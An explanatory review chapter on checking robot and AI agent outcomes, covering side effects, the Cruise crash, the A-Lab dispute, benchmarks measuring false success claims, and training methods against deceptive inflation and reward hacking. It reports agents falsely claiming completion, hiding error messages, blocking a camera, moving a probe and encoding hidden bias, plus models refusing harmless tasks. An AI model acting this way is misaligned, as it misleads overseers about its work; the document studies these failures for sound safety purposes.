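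The result also depends on the home. The model Gemma made no forbidden interventions in the main house, but 15 in 174 runs across ten other homes. A robot that causes no side effects in the kitchen where its developers tested it may cause some in another.

Even when a model notices a side effect, it may carry on. In one task in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a simulated laboratory robot knocks over a bacterial culture, and the operator then asks it to put a tube standing in the spill into a rack. The safe response is to stop and tell someone. The four models that reached this point in the simulator moved the tube in 39 of 40 runs. Across all 11 tasks and all settings, from written questions to the simulated arm, the models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe runs. Two GPT models avoided the spill by refusing the earlier step that causes it. But when controlling the robot, they also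 failed to complete 20% and 28% of similar tasks that had no hazard, so a low rate of unsafe actions doesn't by itself make a robot useful.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco seriously injured a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The taxi's owner, General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's response and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse what the vehicle did. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into a single timeline.

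A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped about 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed to this decision, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

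The taxi's sensors detected one front wheel spinning because the woman's body was holding the car back, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software treated the slipping as a fault in the vehicle's motion, never recognising that a person was there, and stopped the taxi 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

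The taxi should have stayed still because a person was underneath it. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, when staying put would block traffic. The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the collision, and then lost track of her. Koopman argues that this should have been enough to require a person's approval before the taxi moved again. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. It also found no hardware or software fault, which suggests that the problem was in the design and that testing each part against its specification might not have revealed it.

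According to the main findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the accident. Its representatives planned to show a full video and wait for questions. Connection problems probably prevented officials at three meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped operating its cars nationwide and recalled them to update their software, and its chief executive resigned.

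Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that both Cruise and GM were clients of the firm, so its conclusions about intent call for some caution. Liedtke (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the US Justice Department was also investigating. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

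### A routine for finding side effects

A robot can check for side effects in four fairly easy steps, without simulating every possible future. The first is to list the conditions that the job must not disturb, using existing safety standards as a guide. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), another test of household robots, bases its hazards largely on an international guide to child safety. Its categories are fire, heat, falls and other mechanical injuries, electric shock, chemicals and damage to property. Going through them for the soup might produce three conditions: food near the pot stays below 8 °C, the floor stays dry, and the chiller's cable stays clear of the door. The first condition would have covered the chicken even if nobody had thought of it.

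Next, the robot should record these conditions before and after the job. It can photograph the shelf and the floor at six and again at eight. Temperature readings at only those two times would miss the hour when the chicken was warm, so the shelf needs a thermometer that stores its highest reading. A before-and-after comparison also picks up changes that other people caused. A similar chiller without a hot pot gives a rough idea of what would have happened anyway. If food in both chillers got warm, the more likely cause is a power cut or people opening the doors often on a busy evening.

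If a condition has failed, the robot should look for the cause before trying to fix it, unless waiting would be dangerous. The fix can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco. If the temperature reading beside the pot is warm, the robot should call the cook, who can move the chicken or throw it away, rather than switch off the chiller.

Somebody should also look again later, ideally after slow damage has had a chance to appear but while people can still limit it. For the soup, that might be seven the next morning, before anyone starts on lunch. By then, water from the overworked chiller may have pooled under the freezer, or the chiller may have tripped the fuse it shares with the freezer. Before closing the job, the robot should add this visit to its list of pending effects, with the name of the person who will make it. One visit is a compromise, and a job that could cause a slow leak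 or a fire may need more.

Bystanders need a way to report harm that no sensor detects. A phone number on the robot is enough if the person who answers can stop the robot, look up what it did at the time in question and reopen a closed job. Reports also have to reach the people who make decisions. Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but according to Koopman the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since a customer who falls ill two days after eating the chicken may never connect the illness with the restaurant.

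## Stopping agents from claiming success too early

All these checks take time, and a robot can report that the job is done before any of them has run. Suppose the kitchen robot sends the message "soup chilled" at 6:01, while the soup is still hot. The claim is premature if the chiller works and the soup will be cold by eight, but it is a false success if the chiller is broken and the soup will never get cold. A robot can also make the opposite mistake and fail to stop after it has succeeded. For example, it might keep opening the chiller to check soup that is already cold, which delays its next job.

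A test for premature claims has to inspect the world twice, once when the agent makes the claim and once when the effect is due. At 18:01 the soup is hot in both the false success and the premature claim, so a test that inspects it only then counts both claims as false. A test that inspects it only at 20:00 counts the premature claim as correct.

Two tests from 2026, VIGIL and RUIBench, compare agents' claims with the simulated world at the end of each episode. Both measure whether agents claim effects that are absent, and VIGIL also measures failures to stop. Neither separates premature claims from false ones. HomeLoop, the household test with the overheating pan, comes closer to doing so because an agent that declares the job finished too soon fails when the pan ignites. Dai and colleagues' timing criteria also cover late effects, but they concern the state of the home at set times, not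 agents' claims.

### Reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced VIGIL, a set of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The episodes cover eight kinds of task, from checking whether a microwave is open to clearing an obstacle. At each step the agent gets one picture from its own viewpoint and can move, look up or down, act on a point in the picture, or send a final report. It gets no feedback on whether an action worked. The report has a status word, such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a short justification. Each episode allows 5 to 40 steps and ends without a report if the agent uses them up first.

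A program then calculates two scores. The first is the share of episodes in which the world ends up in the right state, and the second also requires a report that matches that state. An agent that switches on a lamp and then wanders around until its steps run out gets credit only on the first. Four of the 20 models show how differently things can go wrong:

| Model | Right state | Right state and right report | Goal reached, no report | False reports of success |
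|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 episodes | 225 episodes |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but their success rates differed by 19.7 points when a correct report was also required. In about half the episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never sent a report and mostly kept moving around the house. Slowness alone doesn't explain the missing reports, because when the main models did report correctly, they took two steps or fewer on average after reaching the goal.

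Sonnet 4's two scores are close together, which might look like a sign of reliable reporting. But the difference between the scores only includes episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and Sonnet 4 seldom did. It falsely reported success in 650 of the 1,000 episodes, which matters far more to an overseer. (The model dates from May 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

For ten of the models, the researchers also measured how much of the task the agent had done when it falsely reported success. Depending on the model, the agent had made no progress in 65% to 88% of these cases, meaning it had not moved closer to the target or changed anything relevant since the start. False reports from agents that had nearly finished were rare. An agent that made no progress may still have acted, for example by switching on the wrong lamp.

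The stricter score can mislead too. One model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, scored zero on all 125 tasks that asked for an object's state because it never used the words "on", "off", "open" or "closed", though it may have read some of the states correctly. An honest report of failure also scores zero, the same as a false report of success. When the researchers replaced every final report with "success" and rescored the same episodes, InternVL rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, even though it would have made a false claim in at least 601 episodes. A developer who tried only to raise this score could therefore make an agent's reports much less honest.

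### Feedback about movement

Some agents might fail to report properly because they waste steps on blocked paths and objects out of reach. To test this, Chen, Fang and colleagues ran the ten models again with two yes-or-no signals after each action. One showed whether the object was too far away to handle, and the other showed whether something had blocked the agent's path, but neither showed whether the task was complete. A real robot can often get such signals from its joints and controllers.

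Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.0 points on the stricter score, Doubao gained 12.6, and Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B each gained 12.1. The other six gained between 0 and 3 points. According to the researchers, the first four already tended to report correctly once they reached the goal, so they benefited from reaching it more often. InternVL's blocked moves fell from about 12 per episode to 7, but it failed to report just as often as before.

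Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its stricter score rose by only 0.9. More of its episodes ended without a report, and others probably ended with an honest report of failure. An overseer would welcome the honest reports, even though they don't raise the score.

### False claims by newer models

In November 2026, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, reported on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which controlled simulated robot arms through each company's coding agent. The 30 tasks included standing dominoes in a row, finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card. Reaching the goal didn't end an episode. The agent had to declare the task complete, give up or reach a limit on time or turns. Each model tried every task through 13 sets of robot commands, which gives 390 episodes per model for the results on claims:

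| Result | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |

The second row is the most relevant to someone who reads "task complete". About a quarter of Opus 5.5's claims of success and a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's were wrong. The third row shows that failing agents usually claimed success, but it is a poor measure of progress because this share can rise while the number of false claims falls. This happened when Opus 5.5 could write short programs instead of ordering one action at a time. Its success rate on three sets of commands rose from 57.8% to 75.6%, and the share of failures that ended in a claim rose from 71.1% to 86.4%. Because there were fewer failures, the number of false claims fell from 27 to 19 in 90 episodes.

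Many of the failures were visible in the last pictures the agent received before it claimed success. The researchers gave these pictures and the instruction to GPT-6 Astra in a new conversation and asked it to judge the result. It recognised 70.2% of Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's, although for the second figure the judge and the agent were the same model. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra, as the agent, mentioned in its closing message that a domino had fallen but still reported that it had finished.

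The judge's results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final picture, such as playing a tune, because the judge rejected many true completions there, and one more because neither model ever succeeded at it in these episodes. Leaving these tasks out makes sense for testing whether agents overlook visible failures, but it makes the judge look better than it would on all 30.

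### Why checking single actions wasn't enough

Bai and colleagues also tried checking each grasp and placement with the robot's own readings and cameras. In one version the agent only received the result of the check, and in another the software also retried failed actions. Each version ran for 60 episodes:

| Version | Tasks completed | Failures that ended in a claim | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
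| No check | 73.3% | 87.5% | 14 |
| Report the result | 73.3% | 81.2% | 13 |
| Report and retry | 66.7% | 75.0% | 15 |

The last column follows from the other two. The share of failures that ended in a claim fell, but the number of false claims hardly changed. With retries, there were simply more failures. (The lower success rate amounts to four episodes, which could be chance.)

The main reason these checks didn't raise success is that a robot can get every action right and still fail the task. It may pick up and put down each domino correctly, but leave gaps so wide that the first domino can't knock over the second. Checking each placement separately doesn't catch this. Knowing that a grasp failed also doesn't show the robot how to grasp better, and only 2 of 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp. The placement check itself made mistakes, disagreeing with human labels in 20%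 of cases.

In the kitchen, the robot could pass separate checks on gripping the pot, putting it down and shutting the door, and the soup could still be warm at eight because the pot is too deep. To catch this failure, somebody has to check whether the outcome statement itself is true.

### The A-Lab dispute

Sometimes the evidence for a claim is available at once, but experts need much longer to work out what it shows. At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that a computer has predicted. A machine measures how each product scatters X-rays, and software analyzes the resulting pattern to determine whether the synthesis worked. In November 2023, its developers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their collaborators reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

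*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the products and concluded that none was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. The software compared each measured pattern with the pattern expected from the target compound. But a mixture of known compounds can produce a similar pattern, so a good match doesn't prove that the target is there.

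In the predicted crystals, each element also had its own fixed places, but in real crystals different elements often share places at random. The two arrangements can look alike in X-ray data. The critics thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

More broadly, they objected that the laboratory had looked for evidence of the target without properly testing other explanations. They argued that anyone claiming a new material should explain why known compounds, leftover ingredients or contamination could not have produced the same data.

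Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he published further data, which he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That aim is reasonable for an experiment, but it doesn't make the software's verdicts more accurate.

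The developers later reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside experts reviewed the work. The resulting *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. It also removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. "New" now means new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

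The record therefore supports 36 successful syntheses but no longer suggests dozens of discoveries. The correction doesn't accept the critics' view that the software misidentified most of the products, so part of the dispute remains.

The correction came in January 2026, more than two years after the paper (Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). The laboratory's newer analysis system sends ambiguous results to a human expert. With that system, the four inconclusive compounds could have been labeled "unknown" from the start.

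### Why agents claim success too early

One explanation is that agents misperceive the scene. VIGIL provides some evidence for this in tasks that only ask for the state of a visible object. Doubao, for example, reported that a closed microwave was open. FailBench also reports that one judge tended to call ambiguous attempts successful. But misperception can't easily explain the fallen domino that GPT-6 Astra described in its closing message, or the failures that the same model recognised in a new conversation.

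An agent may also claim completion out of habit, because it has reached the end of its plan. This fits the fallen domino and the claims in VIGIL that came with no progress. In the 23 tasks that the fresh judge reviewed, Opus 5.5 made 69.7% of its false claims without another observation, and GPT-6 Astra made 92.1% of its false claims that way. The comparison with the fresh judge doesn't prove that habit is the cause, because the judge had a direct question and only a few pictures, while the agent had a long history of plans and actions that may have distracted it from the same evidence.

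Training could produce such a habit. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct claim of success, 0 for admitting failure, and loses c points for a false claim. If it has a probability p of having succeeded, a claim earns

p − c(1 − p)

points on average. This is more than 0 whenever p is above c/(1 + c), the same rule as for a detector's cut-off. With no penalty, c is 0, and it pays to claim success even with a 1% chance of being right. Many tests score agents as if c were 0, so training on such scores would give a model no reason to admit failure.

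This shows how training could cause the problem, but neither VIGIL nor RUIBench tested whether it does. The closest evidence is a comparison in VIGIL of two versions of the model Qwen3-VL-32B. The "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, reached the goal without reporting it in 21 episodes, compared with 166 for the ordinary version. But it made 260 false reports of success, compared with the ordinary version's 153. Versions of one model can evidently differ a lot in how they end episodes, but this comparison doesn't show whether training or the longer reasoning made the difference.

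Better experiments could separate the explanations:

| Experiment | Result that would favour each explanation |
|---|---|
| Just before the report, ask the agent a neutral question about the scene | A wrong answer suggests misperception. A right answer followed by a false claim suggests habit |
| Give the agent an accurate written description of the final scene | Fewer false claims suggest misperception |
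| Let the agent hand over unfinished work as easily as it can claim success | Fewer false claims suggest habit |
| Train copies of one model with different penalties for false claims | A difference between the copies shows that training matters |

Asking the neutral question could make the agent more careful, so the researchers would need to ask it in only some episodes and compare them with the rest. More than one explanation may well be true, since a model can misread some scenes and ignore what it sees in others.

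### A new observation and a separate judge

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agent not to claim success without evidence. VIGIL's standard instructions already did this. Removing two such warnings changed the stricter score by at most 4.8 points for 20 openly available model configurations, so a warning by itself apparently has little effect.

Requiring a new observation before each claim is more promising, since agents made most of the false claims in RUIBench without one. On a real robot, Opus 5.5 succeeded at the domino task when it took 27 replies and looked after each movement. When it used a program instead, it stopped after five replies, and the chain broke at the first domino. Such examples don't show how many false claims the rule would prevent. RUIBench's software already returned new pictures after every reply that moved an arm, so the agents often had the evidence and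 didn't use it.

A test with ordinary computer programs also gives only weak support. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) describes an agent that receives a success mark and a new picture of the window 0.8 seconds after each click or keystroke. The mark means the software carried out the action as asked, and the model has to judge from the picture whether the action had the intended effect. The agent scored 49 out of 49 with these checks and 47 without them, but the team couldn't trace either lost point to a missing check.

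For the soup, the rule also has to specify when to look, so that the agent claims success only from an observation made after the effect is due.

There is better evidence for a separate judge. In the 23 tasks that Bai and colleagues selected, the fresh judge also confirmed 95.4% of Opus 5.5's true completions and 98.7% of GPT-6 Astra's. If these rates applied to 1,000 claims from each model, the result would be:

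| Per 1,000 claims | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| False before judging | 260 | 218 |
| Accepted by the judge | 783 | 813 |
| False among those accepted | 77 (10%) | 42 (5%) |
| True but rejected | 34 | 10 |

The judge would remove most of the false claims but also reject a few true ones. This is a best case, because the judge would do worse on the tasks that the researchers left out, and FailBench shows how poorly detectors perform when success depends on a hidden contact. If the effect comes late, somebody also has to call the judge again when the effect is due.

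### Evidence attached to the report

Each completion claim should include the outcome statement, the supporting readings, and each reading's time and source. The A-Lab's experience is a good reason to keep the raw data as well. Because the original X-ray patterns were available, people could reanalyse them and correct the record. With only a list of 41 successes, they would have had to repeat the syntheses.

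An agent's explanation is not enough to confirm that its action worked. VIGIL required a justification with every report, and false reports came with justifications too. In the RUIBench example, the agent's message mentioned the fallen domino, but a program that checked only whether the agent had declared completion would have missed it. Ordinary software should therefore copy the sensor readings into the report, including any that count against the claim.

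### Status words for late effects

An agent also needs a truthful way to report soup that is still cooling. RUIBench let agents declare completion or give up, and VIGIL's eight status words don't include one for waiting. That is reasonable in tests where the result is visible at once. In a kitchen, an agent with only "success" and "fail" would have to choose between two wrong answers for two hours. Six words cover most cases:

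| Status | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The robot has sent the command | A record of the command |
| Running | The device has begun to carry it out | A reading from the device |
| Awaiting effect | The device is in the right state, but it is too early to judge the effect | Readings of the device state, and a time for the next check |
| Confirmed | The outcome statement holds | The readings that the statement names |
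| Failed | The outcome statement can no longer hold | A reading that rules it out |
| Unknown | A check is overdue, or its evidence is missing or contradictory | A note of what is missing |

Neither VIGIL nor RUIBench tested whether more status words reduce false claims. RoboBrain never used four of the status words it had, which suggests that offering a model better words may not be enough. It is safer to have ordinary software set the status from the readings, so that the model can only request a change to "confirmed".

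The log might look like this for a slightly shallower pot than before, with a time constant of 35 minutes and air at 2 °C. Each core temperature is the average of several readings.

| Time | Event or reading | Status | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | Robot writes the entry and presses start | Ordered | Check the compressor |
| 18:00:05 | Compressor draws current | Running | Check the door |
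| 18:00:10 | Door shut, current steady | Awaiting effect | Read the core at 19:00 |
| 18:01 | Robot's message: "soup chilled" | Awaiting effect | Store the message and reject the claim |
| 19:00 | Core at 12.4 °C | Awaiting effect | Read the core at 20:00 |
| 20:00 | Core at 3.9 °C | Awaiting effect | Start the 30-minute hold |
| 20:30 | Core at 2.8 °C and below 5 °C throughout the hold; desserts below 8 °C since 18:00 | Confirmed | Put the soup on the lunch list |

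The robot doesn't have to wait when its claim is rejected, so it can wash carrots from 18:01 onwards. The program that sets "confirmed" also closes the job, which would help an agent like InternVL that reaches the goal and then keeps acting.

If the door had been ajar, the core would have been at about 10 °C at eight o'clock, and the status would have changed to "failed". If the probe had lost power at half past seven, the status at eight would have been "unknown", and someone would have had to fetch a thermometer. A reading of 3 °C at twenty past eight would have shown that the soup was cold, but not that it had met the deadline.

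"Confirmed" applies only to the outcome statement. The check for side effects at seven the next morning has its own entry, which stays open until somebody does the check. If that person finds that the probe had slipped to the edge of the pot, the software should add a line changing the soup's status to "unknown" and leave the earlier lines in place. The cook can then see that the soup went on the lunch list because of a bad reading, and take it off.

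## What human overseers can check when outcomes come late

Even an accurate log is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose the head cook oversees a robot that does 40 jobs a day. At six o'clock, while the results of several earlier jobs are still unknown, the robot asks permission to chill soup in a deep pot. The cook can see the pot, the plan and the space in the chiller, but can't tell whether the soup will be cold by eight. Nobody consults the cook again at eight, when the result can be checked.

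The kitchen could have the robot ask for approval later. If a pot cools too slowly, the kitchen loses one batch of soup, so the robot could start cooling it without permission. It could then ask at half past eight, with the readings attached, before it puts the soup on the lunch list. Approval beforehand is worth the interruption when nobody can reverse the action, such as throwing food away. Even then, the cook has approved only the plan, so the log should not count the approval as evidence that the plan worked.

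Published test scores do little to help an overseer decide how far to trust a robot's own checks. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks for robots and software agents, and only 3 explicitly assess whether an agent can verify its outcomes.

### Why experience alone doesn't calibrate judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts' intuitions deserve trust when the situation is regular enough to offer useful cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A cook who tastes soup while salting it meets both conditions. The same cook could approve a thousand plans for chilling soup without getting any better at it if only other people saw the results. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People's confidence is well calibrated if the things they call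 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, argued in *The Feedback Sanction* (2000) that emergency doctors rarely learn what happened to patients after handing them over, and tend to assume the patients did well if they hear nothing. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, 118 doctors diagnosed written cases. They were right 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The study shows that experienced people can be almost as confident when they are nearly always wrong as when they are right about half the time, but it didn't test whether feedback would have helped.

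Overseers can record a probability with each approval and compare it with the result. If the cook gives each of 50 jobs a 90% chance of success and 38 succeed, the cook is too optimistic about that kind of job. Memory is a poor substitute for the written number. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people compared pieces of text and the researcher secretly swapped their stated preferences. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A cook who hears two weeks later that the soup was warm may likewise forget having had doubts.

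Feedback can also be missing while the work is going on. In a 1990 paper, the design researcher Donald Norman argued that the usual problem with automation is too little feedback rather than too much automation. One of his examples is a China Airlines jumbo jet that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance, which hid it from the crew, until it could no longer do so. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. Norman pointed out that a human co-pilot would probably have mentioned needing more and more correction. Similarly, a chiller that runs its compressor twice as hard as usual to keep the soup on schedule should report that, even if every temperature is within its limit.

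Overseers also stop looking closely when a machine seems dependable. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simple flight simulator while automation handled engine faults. People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Rare failures are hard to spot even for someone who is looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

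Asking the cook to pay more attention is therefore unlikely to be enough. Airport security software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many of the fakes they catch. Kitchen software could likewise insert a few false records, such as a cooling curve that levels off at 9 °C, as long as it removes them before anyone throws away good soup because of them.

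### What raters reward when they can't see the outcome

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two attempts and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the agent to earn high scores from that model. This can go wrong if the raters see only part of what happened. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people rating it.

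Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this happens. A rater sees some evidence o and has a belief B(s | o) about each course of events s that could have produced it. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the attempt looks to the rater as if it is worth

v(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s).

The rater then prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−b(v(o₁) − v(o₂)))),

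where a higher b means more consistent choices. Training on enough of these comparisons teaches the agent to maximise v, which is how good its work looks.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees an empty log doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater gives a hidden failure the probability q, the empty log looks worth −6q. That is better than −5 whenever q is below 5/6, so training favours hiding a failure unless the rater is at least 83% sure that an empty log conceals one. (The numbers are invented, but in the researchers' own simulation the agent stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion that their theory predicted.)

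Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means raising the apparent score by making raters overestimate the work. An agent can also make its work worse in order to stop raters underestimating it, which they call overjustification. For example, a kitchen robot might warm the soup by opening the chiller every ten minutes to photograph the thermometer. The researchers prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the best one doesn't look best, then the first must show at least one of these faults compared with the second. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

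Developers who know exactly what raters believe can correct for it. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy and corrected training found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, nobody knows raters' beliefs that precisely. Even perfect knowledge doesn't help if two outcomes of different value always look the same. At 18:01, for example, hot soup looks the same in a working chiller as in a broken one, so a rater who has to judge then can reward only a closed door and a confident message.

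Another approach is to check more of the record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained a monitor that reads everything the agent did and reports any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the report. If the report is correct, the monitor gains a point and the agent is penalized. The monitor loses a point if it makes a false report or misses a deception. In a role-playing test with small language models, this method reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative. It should help with hidden error messages, but not with effects that haven't happened yet.

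### Showing raters the consequences first

If the outcome comes too late for the rating, developers can wait for it or simulate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated it in *RLHS*, where they trained chatbots to advise customers in an online shop with three products. The chatbots could see each product's features, but the customers couldn't. The outcome scored 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

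In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the rater instead of people. It played the customers, compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with better service. It rated one chatbot right after the simulated purchase decision, and the other only after it was told whether the product met the customer's requirement. Training with immediate ratings made customers steadily more satisfied while their true score fell below zero, whereas training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and the true score.

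The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
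| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to an overseer because it shows almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that misled them. In one simulated conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended the cheapest set and said it was 8K, though the shop hadn't specified its resolution. The other chatbot recommended the cheapest set that had 8K resolution.

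Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be perfect. An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence with optimistic claims. Those claims can't change whether a simulated television has 8K resolution, so the chatbot gains nothing by making them. The argument is convincing for a shop, where the outcome is a feature in a table. A kitchen simulator would have to predict how a particular pot cools, and if it ignored the pot's depth, it would reward the robot for using deep pots.

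### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued for the opposite approach, in which the outcome doesn't affect the reward. They worry that an agent trained on results may learn to influence the measurement. A kitchen robot rewarded based on the probe's reading at eight o'clock could learn to slide the probe to the edge of the pot at half past seven.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this a multi-step reward hack, because moving the probe earns nothing until the later reading. Ordinary training encourages it by choosing actions for their immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. Their method instead chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

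r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Moving the probe then earns a reward only if it looks useful to the overseer at half past seven.

One test of MONA used a small grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the agent used this trick in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA, when it did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

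In another test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The correct answers in the data depended on nationality. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and used the tone to make its decision.

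The researchers then calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task and rewarding the summary according to the result, instead of asking for a prediction. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen model also responded to the tone. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about hindsight in general. Their experiment didn't test the shopping method, in which the chatbot could influence what the customer bought but not whether the product was suitable. The risk depends on whether the agent can affect the result by a route that the overseer wouldn't approve of, as a robot can if it is able to reach the probe.

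An agent trained with MONA can learn only strategies whose value the overseer recognises in advance. The researchers' example of a strategy this would exclude is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent a bad action that earns approval in a single step, such as a persuasive false report, and it doesn't correct the overseer's mistakes. The researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

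It also depends on a good source of approval. Heath replaced the grid test's perfect approval with a learned model's predictions. The best version never used the camera trick but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The agent had probably not trained for long enough, since these trial runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

| Basis of the reward | Protects against | Main cost |
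|---|---|---|
| The full record of the attempt | Concealed actions | Contains nothing about effects still to come |
| Simulated consequences | Claims that sound better than the result | Needs a good simulator that the agent can't steer |
| Real results, once known | Errors in a simulator | Training has to wait, and the agent may tamper with the measurement |
| The overseer's foresight | Schemes that need several steps | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand earn nothing |

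A kitchen could reward the robot for steps that look sensible to the cook overseeing it, and use real results to teach the cook which steps to approve. Those results should come from an instrument the robot can't touch. Otherwise, the robot could move the probe, and the false readings would teach the cook to approve of deep pots.

### The arithmetic of late audits

Some results take much longer than soup. Suppose the robot seals jars of pickles, and a bad seal shows only after 14 days, when the lid starts to bulge. At 40 jars a day, the robot has sealed

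40 × 14 = 560

jars before anyone learns whether today's method works. The number doesn't shrink as time passes, because each day adds 40 new jars and gives a verdict on 40 old ones. If the method fails 5% of the time, about 28 of the 560 are bad. Correcting the method on day 15 doesn't repair them.

The kitchen then has to decide how many jars to check. Suppose someone picks 60 at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

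(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
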